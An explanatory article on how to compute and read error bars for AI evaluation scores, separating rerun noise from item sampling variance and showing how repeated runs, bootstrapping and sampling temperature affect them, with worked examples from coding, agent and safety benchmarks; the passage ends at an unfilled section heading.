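# Separating rerun noise from item sampling variance in AI evaluation error bars

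## What is an error bar on an AI evaluation score meant to cover?

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. The model attempts a set of questions, prompts or tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) marks each attempt, and the average mark becomes the score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and outside organisations use them to rank models across companies. An error bar is a line through a plotted score, or a "±" figure after a printed one, that shows how much the score might have differed by chance. How long it should be depends on which sources of variation count as chance, and evaluators differ on this.

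Suppose two models take a safety test made of 400 requests for harmful help. Model A gives the help 10% of the time and model B 7% of the time, so B looks safer by three points. That gap could have come out differently for several reasons. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model that refuses a request today may comply with it tomorrow. The machines running the test also matter. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the same command-line tasks with the same Claude model under six allowances of computing resources, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the tightest allowance to 0.5% with no cap. The requests themselves could also have been different. Whoever wrote the 400 might have written others, and if a program generated them from templates, a second batch would differ from the first even with the program and templates unchanged.

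Many published scores make no allowance for any of this. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced language-model benchmarks (published tests run on many models). Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results. This figure is generous, since a plain error bar was enough to qualify. It is also rough, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles agreed only moderately across all the questions (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Practice has changed since 2024, though *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026), a survey of the available methods, still describes adoption as uneven.

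### A score and its standard error

An *item* is one question, prompt or task, and an evaluation has N of them. A *run* is one attempt by a model at one item, with K runs per item. A *full run* is one pass through all N items. Each item i has a probability p_i that the model passes it or, in a safety test, misbehaves on it. Evaluators can't observe p_i directly, so they have to estimate it from the K runs. Four passes out of five, for example, are consistent with a p_i of 0.6, 0.8 or 0.95. The *score* is the average result over all items and runs.

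The *standard error* is the standard deviation of the score over hypothetical repetitions of the evaluation, which is roughly how far one result typically falls from the long-run average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for pass/fail items with one run each as √(s(1 − s)/N), where s is the score and N is the number of items. Model A scored 10% on 400 requests, so its standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 points. Model B's is 1.3 points.

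A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. It runs from 7.1% to 12.9% for model A and from 4.5% to 9.5% for model B. Over many repetitions, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. The standard error of the gap between two separately tested models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here about 2.0 points. The 95% interval for B's three-point advantage therefore runs from about −0.9 to 6.9 points. This interval includes zero, so on this analysis the test has not shown that B is safer.

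The multiplier 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent draws approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation fails when there are few items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that methods based on the theorem usually underestimate the uncertainty, often dramatically, when there are fewer than a few hundred items. The 400 requests are near the lower limit of where these methods are safe to use.

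However, the definition is incomplete, because an evaluator could repeat the evaluation with the same 400 requests or with 400 new ones.

### The same items, or new ones

A *fixed-set claim* is about the model's expected score on exactly these items, so its error bar needs to cover only *rerun noise*, the variance from rerunning the same model on the same items. A *population claim* is about the model's expected score on the whole population of items these were drawn from. Its error bar must cover *item variance* as well as rerun noise, because p_i differs from item to item and another set would have a different mix of easy and hard items.

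*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example that isolates the difference. Two models answer the same 100 true/false questions. Model A gets a random 50 right and model B a random 52. Both are deterministic, so their answers never change between runs and rerun noise is zero. The fixed-set claim that B does better on these 100 questions is therefore true and needs no error bar.

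Scores of 50 and 52 on a 100-question test are almost no evidence that the second model is better on the wider population of questions. If a model has an even chance of being right on any question the test-writer picks, its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The difference between two such models has a standard deviation of about 7, so two models of equal ability would finish at least two questions apart in roughly five tests out of six. Rerunning the same test would not help, because it would produce 50 and 52 every time.

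The same thing can happen in the safety test, where model A might comply with the same 40 of the 400 requests every time and refuse the other 360, or might comply with any request one time in ten. Either way it scores about 10%, and the formula gives 1.5 points. In the first case, all of the 1.5 points comes from the choice of requests, and the fixed-set bar shrinks to zero. In the second, all of it is rerun noise, and the two claims need the same bar. These cases look the same in a single full run, which is one reason to run each item more than once.

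What an error bar should cover depends on the claim people want to make. Wang allows that the claim is sometimes about a fixed set of questions, such as a driving-theory test with a published question list or a handful of problems whose solution matters in itself. A list of known attacks that a developer has promised to block would be similar. But most benchmarks serve as evidence about some underlying ability or tendency, and Wang argues that the evaluator must then account for the variation between questions. That seems right, because people don't usually choose a model for its performance on the 164 specific programming exercises in HumanEval, a well-known coding benchmark.

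*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws this distinction between *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed benchmark, and *generalized accuracy*, performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. It reports results for 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, plots both kinds of interval for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of questions. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

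The plot also shows the opposite error, in which an evaluator applies the textbook formula to a claim about a fixed set of items and gets bars that are much too wide. The formula includes variance from the choice of items, which is irrelevant to such a claim. NIST gives a real example that parallels the two versions of model A. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about the validity of logical arguments. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, but their results varied more between questions.

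### An old quarrel in psycholinguistics

Psychologists who study language have faced this problem too. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticised the statistics used in experiments on words and memory. Suppose forty people read twenty nouns and twenty verbs, and they read the nouns faster. The usual test treated the people as a sample but the words as fixed, so a significant result supported a claim only about other people reading the same forty words. Researchers nevertheless drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. To do that, they needed to treat the words as a sample too, because people might have read twenty other nouns more slowly than the verbs.

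Clark's remedy was min F′, a test that combines one analysis across people (F1) with another across words (F2). Forster and Dickinson compared these tests by simulation in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, F1 or F2 alone produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, so a test designed to give a false positive one time in twenty could give one half the time. But where items differed little from each other, min F′ was very conservative and would miss real effects.

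In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (1999), Raaijmakers and colleagues wrote that the critique had profoundly affected how researchers ran such analyses, but they complained of misconceptions about it. The main objection, as Schuurman (2011) explains in lecture slides on this debate, is that Clark's argument assumes experimenters sample words randomly and independently, which they often do not. They match the nouns and verbs for length and frequency, or they rotate the same words through all the conditions. These precautions remove most of the bias in F1, the analysis across people, and Schuurman concludes that F1 is enough when the experimenter has taken them carefully.

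Two models being compared usually attempt the same items, so an item that is hard for both does not favour either. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at score differences item by item. It does not make the gap between 52 and 50 reliable, though. Those two models answered the same hundred questions but failed on different ones, so either could score higher on the next hundred.

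### A population that nobody has sampled

A statistical claim about a population has to specify the population. Miller asks the reader to suppose that an evaluation's questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population of questions. Under this assumption, "the skill that this test measures" means the average score over the whole super-population, which the N items in the evaluation are used to estimate.

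The supposition that items are randomly sampled is literally false for most benchmarks. Bean and colleagues recorded how benchmark items were chosen in each of the 445 articles they reviewed. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined space of tasks, and 7.0% used it exclusively. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data was readily available, and 27.0% relied on it in part. Of the benchmarks, 42.6% reused items from earlier ones.

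Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those problems would not predict its performance on problems with larger numbers, which language models struggle with. Adding more AIME problems to the test would make the score more precise but would not fix this.

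An evaluator who picks items for convenience still cannot use the shorter, fixed-set error bar for a claim about mathematics in general, because another convenient set would have given another score. Convenient sets may also all be biased in the same direction, and a standard error cannot detect this because it measures only scatter. For a claim about a population, the usual error bar is therefore closer to a minimum than to a full account of the possible error.

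There is an exception, similar to the one in psycholinguistics. Of the benchmarks, 55.2% used at least some targeted sampling, in which the designers map out a space of tasks and deliberately pick items across it. If every version of a test would contain the same balance of topics, the versions differ less than random draws would, and the simple formula overstates the scatter. It is hard to say how often this matters in practice. An evaluator can at least describe the population ("requests for harmful help in English, written by contractors in one month") so that readers can judge whether it is the one they care about.

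### Reading a published bar

Readers need to know which statistic an error bar shows and what varied in producing it, but chart labels often omit both.

Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that most of the error bars he saw from AI companies extended one standard error to each side. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, but viewers tend to read it as nearly certain to do so. In the safety test, these bars would run from 8.5% to 11.5% for model A and from 5.7% to 8.3% for model B. The interval for the gap between the models included zero, but B would look like the clear winner because the bars don't overlap.

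Comparing scores by eye is also unreliable with longer bars, such as 95% intervals. Arawjo notes that two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so a gap that large would arise between equal models less than 1% of the time. Two models can therefore really differ even when their 95% intervals overlap. Computing an interval for the gap itself is safer.

Sometimes a comparison between models comes out the same whatever the error bars cover. In September 2026, R&D World reported Anthropic's results on a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, with standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Claude Opus 5 scored 29.0%, a gap too large to be noise. The 4.3-point gap between Opus 5 and the older Fable 5, which scored 24.7%, is well within the noise.

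It is harder to guess from a chart which source of variation the error bars cover than which statistic they show. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) has a graph of accuracy on 76 problems that at least one human expert had solved, with five runs per problem. The caption reads "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems." A bootstrap redraws data at random from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score each time to see how much it varies. Here each round redrew from the five attempts at each problem but kept all 76 problems, so the bars cover only rerun noise. Arawjo points out that the caption also doesn't specify whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals.

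On this benchmark, leaving out item sampling variance makes the error bars much narrower. The models solved most of the 76 problems either every time or never, so there is little rerun noise. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.4%, and of the problems it solved at least once, it solved 86% in at least four of five runs. If it solved most of those in all five, the standard error from rerun noise is around 1 point. Treating the 76 problems as a sample of bioinformatics problems gives a standard error of about 4 points. The caption is accurate, but a reader who applied the bars to bioinformatics in general would be far too confident in the score.

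Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a public leaderboard for the same benchmark, describes its method more fully. Each score is the mean of three full runs, and the bar is the standard error across the three run-level scores. The bar therefore reflects anything that shifts a whole run at once, such as an overloaded server. But every run uses the same problems, so again the bar supports only a claim about that fixed set. Three runs are also few, so a 95% interval needs a multiplier of about 4.3 instead of 1.96.

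On November 5, 2026, the top five models on that leaderboard scored between 79.26% and 81.11%. The published count of failed attempts implies about 90 problems per full run. For a claim about new problems of the same kind, a score near 80% would have a standard error of between 2.4 and 4.2 points, depending on how consistently the model solves the same problem. The top five are spread over 1.85 points, less than even the smallest of these standard errors, though comparing the models problem by problem could reduce the error on the differences between them.

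The meaning of "within error bars" depends on what the bars cover. Anthropic used the phrase in September 2026 when Claude Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below its predecessor in net accuracy on factual questions. If the bars cover only rerun noise, the phrase means that running the same questions again could reverse the order, whereas if they include item variance, it means that using a new set of questions could reverse it.

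METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, resamples at more levels. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a bootstrap that redraws families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. The resulting intervals account for rerunning the model, choosing different tasks, and leaving out an entire family of tasks.

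## How is the variance of a score split between reruns and items?

The variance of a score is the sum of item variance and rerun noise. An evaluator can use the two terms to estimate how much adding items or runs would reduce the variance.

### Deriving the split

The outcome of one run on one item depends on two random steps. First, the test-writer draws an item from the population, which sets the pass probability p_i. Then the model passes or fails with that probability. By the *law of total variance*, a standard result in probability theory, the total variance of the outcome is the variance of its expected value after the first step plus the average variance that the second step adds.

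After the first step, the expected outcome is p_i, and the variance of p_i across the population is the *item variance*. The second step adds p_i(1 − p_i), the variance of a single pass/fail trial, and the average of this over items is the *rerun variance*. An item that the model passes half the time contributes 0.25, the maximum, and an item that it always passes or always fails contributes nothing.

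Now let the model attempt the item K times and average the results. The same p_i applies to all K runs, so the item variance does not change. The runs are otherwise independent, so averaging them divides the rerun variance by K. Averaging over N independently drawn items then divides both parts by N:

variance of the score = (item variance + rerun variance / K) / N

The square root of this variance is the standard error for a population claim. Adding items shrinks both parts of the variance, while adding runs shrinks only the rerun part. For a fixed-set claim, the item variance is excluded, so the total variance is rerun variance / (N × K).

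*Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) shows that with pass/fail scores, the rerun variance and the item variance always sum to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the expected score over the population. This is why both versions of model A had the same standard error after one run per request. With five runs per request, the standard error for new requests would still be 1.5 points for the version that always complies with the same 40 requests, but about 0.7 points for the version that might comply with any request.

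Papers on evaluation give these quantities different names. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, call them "epistemic" (uncertainty from limited knowledge) and "aleatoric" (uncertainty from chance).

| Source | Item variance | Rerun variance |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | variance of the conditional mean | mean conditional variance |
| Wang | data variance | prediction variance |
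| Zhou and colleagues | epistemic component | aleatoric component (after division by K) |

### Estimating the two parts

An evaluator sees only the share of runs that passed on each item and has to estimate the two variances from these pass rates.

The estimated rerun variance is the average over items of p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) × K/(K − 1), where p̂_i is item i's pass rate over its K runs. The factor K/(K − 1) is needed because the runs lie closer to their own average than to the true p_i, which would make the estimate too small. The estimated item variance is the sample variance of the pass rates minus 1/K times the estimated rerun variance.

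Suppose a model attempts four items five times each and passes 5, 4, 1 and 0 times. The pass rates are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the score is 0.5.

- **Rerun variance.** The first and last items contribute nothing. The middle two each contribute 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.20. The average over four items is 0.10.
- **Item variance.** The squared distances from 0.5 are 0.25, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.25, which sum to 0.68. Dividing by N − 1 = 3 gives 0.227, and subtracting 0.10/5 = 0.02 leaves about 0.207.
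- **Standard error for new items.** √((0.207 + 0.02) / 4) = 0.24.
- **Standard error for these four items.** √(0.10 / 20) = 0.07.

Four items are far too few for a trustworthy interval, but the arithmetic is the same for 400. The example divides by N − 1, while Wang divides by N, which would give an item variance of 0.15 here. The two versions hardly differ with hundreds of items. In Wang's tests, corrections for small N made the estimates worse.

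The standard error for new items does not require the split. The sample variance of the pass rates, 0.227, already includes the rerun noise that remains after averaging, so dividing it by N and taking the square root gives 0.24. Miller recommends this method, which averages the runs for each item and then computes the standard error across the item averages. It works even with one run per item. The fixed-set error bar does require the rerun variance, which takes at least two runs per item to estimate. With a single run, each item's pass rate is 0 or 1, so every item looks perfectly consistent.

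### Why few runs inflate the item variance

Forgetting to subtract rerun variance / K is an easy mistake, and it inflates the estimate of item variance most when K is small. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each item, so the true item variance is zero. After two runs per item, about a quarter of the items have no passes, half have one and a quarter have two. These pass rates have a variance of 0.125, all of it from rerun noise.

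Adding more items does not remove this bias, because each new item has it too. With 10,000 items instead of 100, the estimate would vary less around 0.125. Subtracting half of the 0.25 rerun variance, or 0.125, removes the bias.

Wang measured the error on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using about 1,000 real answers per problem from each of two models as the truth. Wang then drew only five answers per problem and estimated the variance components of the difference between the two models' scores. Without the correction, the relative error was about 70%, even when resampling expanded the set to 2,000 problems. The error is large here because item variance mostly cancels when similar models attempt the same items, so the rerun noise left in the estimate is large relative to the remaining item variance. An error of 70% with five runs means that the rerun variance was about 3.5 times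 the item variance.

The same leak seems to explain a puzzling result about AI agents, models that use tools over many steps. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times per item and reported the *intraclass correlation* of runs within an item, which is the item variance divided by the sum of the item and rerun variances. It is 1 if the model always gets the same result on the same item, and 0 if every item has the same p_i. On the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and reasoning, GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.648 with two runs per item to 0.561 with 64.

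A bias in Mustahsan and colleagues' formula for item variance predicts most of the decline in the correlation, which they attribute to regression to the mean. The formula doesn't subtract the rerun variance divided by the number of runs. Their results at 64 runs imply an item variance of about 0.100 and a rerun variance of about 0.078. With two runs, the bias would add half of the rerun variance to the item variance, giving a correlation of 0.64. They advise 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex ones so that the correlation can stabilize. It probably stabilizes largely because the bias shrinks as runs are added. The subtraction would remove the bias with as few as two runs, though an estimate from two runs would still be noisier than one from 32.

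### Why pooling all the runs is wrong

With K runs per item, applying the textbook formula to all N × K results as if they were separate trials gives the wrong standard error. In the worked example, the 20 runs would give √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.11, which is too small for a claim about new items (0.24) and too large for a claim about these four items (0.07).

The test has four items, each run five times, but the pooled formula treats the 20 runs as independently drawn items. Five runs of a hard item mostly give the same information, so the error bar is too short for a claim about the population of items. It is too long for a claim about these four items alone, because it still includes item variance.

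The size of both errors depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ. For new items, the pooled error bar is too short by a factor of √(1 + (K − 1)ρ), which grows with every added run. For the fixed set, it is too long by a factor of √(1 / (1 − ρ)). Pooling is right only if ρ is zero, which means every item is equally hard for the model.

Treating reruns as independent samples is an easy mistake to make, even for people who know about it. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the pooled formula for the standard error, then warn a page later that pooling individual runs violates the independence assumption. For GPT-4o on the 53 easiest GAIA questions, with 64 runs each, the pooled formula would give a 95% interval of about ±1.4 points around a score of 22.7%. They published an interval of ±8.7 points, which matches a calculation from the item averages.

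Software can prevent the error by default. Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. According to its documentation page *Scoring Metrics*, it averages repeated runs into one score per item before computing metrics such as the standard error. Users can switch the averaging off, and the metrics are then computed with every run as a separate observation.

Evaluators who bootstrap have to decide whether to redraw only the items or the runs as well. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), on Indeed's engineering blog, tests the options on a simulated model with a true accuracy of 70%, using 200 items and five runs of each. Redrawing items and keeping all their runs together gave 95% intervals that averaged 5.9 points wide and contained the true value 95.2% of the time. Redrawing the runs too increased the average width to 7.8 points,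 and the intervals contained the true value 98.9% of the time. The second method counts rerun noise twice, because the item averages already include it. The simulated ρ was only about 0.025, so rerun noise dominated and counting it twice widened the intervals unusually much.

Indeed also tried replacing each item's runs with their most common answer. With three runs, the resulting intervals contained the true accuracy only 6.7% of the time, and with five runs they never did, because a majority vote performs better than a single answer. If a model is right 70% of the time on a two-way question, the majority of three answers is right about 78% of the time. Majority-vote accuracy is worth measuring if the deployed system will take a vote, but it is not the model's expected score on a single attempt.

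### Sixteen models on 99 coding problems

Zhou and colleagues measured the two parts on real coding tests. In March 2026, they collected the 100 most recent public problems on LeetCode, a programming exercise website. Sixteen models from five providers each wrote Python solutions under two prompts, one detailed and one minimal, with five runs per problem and prompt. A solution passed only if LeetCode's judge returned "Accepted". The researchers set the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0.3 wherever the provider allowed it. They excluded one problem because five requests returned no response, leaving 99 problems and 15,840 judged runs.

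Under the detailed prompt, models passed all five runs or failed all five on an average of 79.7% of the problems. The median intraclass correlation was 0.74, with a range from 0.59 to 0.95. The median and range cover 14 of the models, because Zhou and colleagues excluded two whose settings were inconsistent or outside their control.

The pooled interval was too narrow by a median factor of 2.05 for claims about new problems and too wide by a median factor of 1.96 for claims about these 99 problems. The three examples below show how much these factors vary across models. Widths are for the full 95% interval, in percentage points.

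| Model | Score | Intraclass correlation | Pooled width | Width for new problems | Width for these 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.59 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.78 | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.95 | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

For the new-problem intervals, Zhou and colleagues resampled both problems and runs, a method that Indeed found makes intervals too wide. They acknowledge that this counts rerun noise twice, but the noise was so small on this benchmark that the double-counting widened the intervals by less than 5% in their simulations. In the same simulations, the pooled 95% interval contained the population mean only 60% to 72% of the time.

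With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the 16-model leaderboard were unresolved, meaning it was unclear at the 95% level which model would do better on new problems. These included both pairs in the top three, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.7%, o4-mini 86.1% and DeepSeek-R1 84.0%. The pairs were unresolved even though the analysis had the benefit of comparing all models on the same redrawn problems.

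Some of those pairs do differ on the fixed set. Qwen-Plus scored 63.6% and its neighbour GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%. Based on the published rerun variances, rerun noise alone gives that gap a standard error of about 1.5 points. Qwen-Plus is therefore very probably better on these 99 problems, but this doesn't establish whether it would be better on a different 99.

### How much reruns can buy

Since more runs shrink only one of the two parts, there is a limit to what they can achieve. Zhou and colleagues call it the variance ceiling. With one run per item, the variance of the score is (item variance + rerun variance) / N, and with infinitely many runs it is item variance / N. The ratio of the two is

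ceiling = 1 + rerun variance / item variance

This equals 1/ρ. With a ceiling of 2, unlimited reruns could at most halve the variance of the score. That would shorten the error bar by about 29%, because its length is proportional to the square root of the variance.

In the LeetCode study, the median ceiling was 1.34, so unlimited reruns could shorten the interval for new problems by at most 14% for the median model. The largest possible reduction was 23%, for Gemini 3 Flash (ceiling 1.71), and the smallest was about 2%, for Qwen-Turbo (ceiling 1.05). Changing the prompt moved a model's ceiling by a median of only 0.05. After five runs, rerun noise made up 6.4% of the remaining variance for the median model.

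Reruns can reduce the variance much more on other benchmarks. Miller works through a hypothetical test in which p_i is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The item variance is then 1/12 and the rerun variance 1/6, so reruns can reduce the total variance at most threefold. Compared with one run per item, two runs remove a third of the variance and four remove half.

The reduction in variance can be even larger in real results. Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per item at temperature 0.7 from four open models. On MuSR, a set of 756 puzzles that need several steps of reasoning, the standard error for Ministral 8B was 1.82 points with one answer per item and 0.91 with 50, so the variance fell by a factor of 4. For Llama 3.1 70B, the standard error fell from 1.80 to 1.40, which reduced the variance by a factor of about 1.65. The single-answer figures come from runs in which the model always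 chose its most likely next word, but this hardly affects the comparison, because the total variance of a pass/fail test depends only on the score and the scores were similar. The ceiling on the reduction therefore depends on the model as well as the benchmark.

Agents also seem to have more rerun noise than the LeetCode results suggest. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, from three models in two agent set-ups. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between full runs, with standard deviations above 1.5 points. The total standard error of one full run on 500 pass/fail items is at most 2.2 points, so a rerun standard deviation of 1.5 points accounts for at least 45% of the variance. If the runs were independent, that implies a ceiling of at least 1.8. The correlations that Mustahsan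 and colleagues found on agent tasks, from 0.30 to 0.77, imply ceilings from about 1.3 to 3.3.

Mustahsan and colleagues also propose using the intraclass correlation to measure an agent's reliability, and argue that gains in accuracy are trustworthy only if the correlation rises too. That reading can mislead when scores differ a lot. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with a correlation of 0.30 and GPT-5 scored 44.2% with a correlation of 0.63, which they describe as a dramatic improvement in consistency. But their figures imply a rerun variance of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results on the same question varied more. GPT-4o consistently failed almost every question, so its results differed little between questions, and even a small rerun variance was a large share of the total. A safety test in which misbehaviour is rare could produce a low correlation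 for the same reason.

When the ceiling is low, rerunning items is useful mainly for discovering that it is low. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per item before deciding whether to do more. When they estimated the ceiling this way from half of their problems and checked it against the other half, the average error was 0.18 to 0.27. That error is large relative to a median ceiling of 1.34, but the estimate is still accurate enough to distinguish a benchmark where reruns barely shrink the error bar from one where they could halve it. The number of runs to add after the pilot depends on the cost of a new item, which the later discussion of budgets covers.

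### What the formula assumes

Dividing by K is valid only if runs on the same item are independent once p_i is fixed. Dividing by N requires items to be drawn independently, which fails when several questions share a passage or scenario. Independence between runs can be partly tested by comparing two estimates of rerun noise. The first uses the variation within each item, as in the worked example. The second is the variance of the scores from K full runs, which the Vals AI leaderboard uses. Wang shows that the two agree on average if runs are independent, and that the second is less precise because it discards item-level detail. But the second also picks up a *shared run effect*, a shift that moves many items together in one full run, so a large disagreement between the two estimates suggests that such an effect is present.

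The results of Zhang and colleagues probably include a case where something shifted entire runs. They report the gap between the best and worst single runs, which for 50 independent runs should be about 4.5 times the rerun standard error of one run. For Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the predicted gap is about 2.3 points, which matches the reported gap. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same problems, the predicted gap is about 3 points, but the reported gap is 18.6 points, which is too large to plausibly come from chance in individual answers.

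Zhou and colleagues could only partly test whether the runs were independent. Pass rates for the five run labels differed by at most 1.4 points, which is compatible with chance. But the providers processed all requests in batches in an unknown order, so this comparison would not have revealed slow drift over several hours. It also would not have revealed a provider storing one answer and returning it five times, which would have made the model look perfectly consistent. The judge's time limit can have the opposite effect, adding to the apparent rerun variance, because identical code can pass or fail it on different submissions. Programs exceeded the limit in 7.3% of runs.

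The figure of 14% is also specific to this benchmark. It comes from 99 Python problems, which were chosen for being recent rather than sampled from a defined population, and most were either very easy or very hard for each model. A test with more items of middling difficulty would have a higher ceiling. Zhou and colleagues warn against applying the median to any single model, and their estimate for Gemini 3 Flash has a 95% interval from 1.41 to 2.28. Rerun variance also depends directly on temperature, and they used only one setting, below the 0.6 to 1.0 common in studies that sample many solutions per problem.

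## What does sampling temperature do to the error bar?

Most rerun noise comes from the random way a language model chooses its words. Setting the sampling temperature to zero can therefore shorten the error bar for a claim about only the items tested. It mostly doesn't help with a claim about new items, because the variance removed from reruns reappears as item variance.

### From token probabilities to p_i

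A model writes its response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number z_j, the *logit*, for every token j in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model turns the logits into probabilities and draws the next token from them:

probability of token j = exp(z_j / T) / (sum of exp(z_k / T) over all tokens k)

When the temperature T is 1, the logits are unchanged. Lowering T widens the gaps between them, which shifts probability toward the more likely tokens. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest logit, which is called *greedy decoding*.

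Suppose a model answers a true/false question with a single token and gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 at temperature 1. That probability is the item's p_i. It rises to 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and to 1 at temperature 0. If p_i were 0.4 at temperature 1, it would fall to 0.31 and then to 0. Lowering the temperature moves each p_i away from one half by making the more likely answer even more likely.

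For longer responses, p_i is the total probability of all the responses that the grader would pass. Temperature acts on each token, and an early token can change everything after it, so the simple rounding rule no longer holds. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model starts a problem with method A 40% of the time and with methods B and C 30% each, and only B and C lead to the right answer. The model passes 60% of the time at temperature 1, but it always fails at temperature 0 because it always picks A.

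Evaluators can also make runs repeatable by fixing the *seed*, the starting number for the computer's random number generator. Wang points out that fixing the seed leaves the expected score unchanged, while lowering the temperature changes it, but calls both methods brittle because they work only on the exact same model. A fixed seed also doesn't remove the error, because the evaluator still has one arbitrary draw per item and gets the same draw each time. Five runs with one seed could therefore show no rerun variance, even if the model's answers vary greatly across seeds.

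### Where the variance goes

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, and gives two examples with single-token true/false questions. The first is the hypothetical test from the previous section, with p_i spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1 (item variance 1/12, rerun variance 1/6). At temperature 0, every p_i above one half becomes 1 and every p_i below it becomes 0. Half the items now always pass and half always fail, so the rerun variance falls to zero but the item variance triples to 1/4.

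The total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, because the expected score is one half at both. Temperature changes how much of that variance an evaluator can remove by rerunning each item, as the table shows for a test of 400 items. The middle row comes from applying the temperature formula to Miller's assumption. The standard errors are in percentage points and are for a claim about new items.

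| Temperature | Item variance | Rerun variance | Standard error, one run per item | Standard error, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.107 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Lowering the temperature does not reduce the standard error when the evaluator runs each item once, and it forgoes the reduction of over 40% that averaging many runs at temperature 1 would give. Two items with p_i of 0.45 and 0.55 are nearly the same difficulty at temperature 1, but greedy decoding makes the first a certain failure and the second a certain pass. The score then depends heavily on how many of the sampled items happen to have p_i above 0.5.

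In Miller's second example, lowering the temperature to 0 changes the expected score itself. Here p_i is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so the expected score at temperature 1 is 2/3. At temperature 0 it is 3/4, because three quarters of the items have p_i above one half. (Miller's text gives p = 1/4 for the rounded distribution, but this is a misprint, since the stated mean is 3/4.) The item variance rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. The total variance falls slightly, from 0.222 to 0.188, but the score now has a bias of 8.3 points, which no error bar would reveal. On 400 items, that bias is nearly four standard errors.

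This bias could badly mislead evaluators in a safety test. If the first token determines whether model A complies, the version that complies with any harmful request one time in ten would refuse all 400 requests at temperature 0. The evaluator would report a harmful response rate of zero with no rerun noise, but users at temperature 1 would still get harmful help 10% of the time. The other version of model A, which always complies with the same 40 requests, would score 10% at either temperature.

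Real models show the same trade-off. Wang measured rerun noise and item variance in the score differences between many pairs of models on CRUXEval, a benchmark on which models predict the inputs or outputs of short programs. Rerun noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and item variance was larger at 0.2, but their total was about the same at both temperatures. Across other benchmarks, rerun noise tended to be larger than item variance at temperatures from 0.7 to 1. The pattern is less certain for models that reason step by step before answering, because their total noise at low temperature did not follow the formula that fitted the rest.

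The LeetCode study mostly used a temperature of 0.3. At a temperature of 1, the same models would probably have had more rerun variance and less item variance, so reruns would have narrowed the error bar more.

### Refusals at four temperatures

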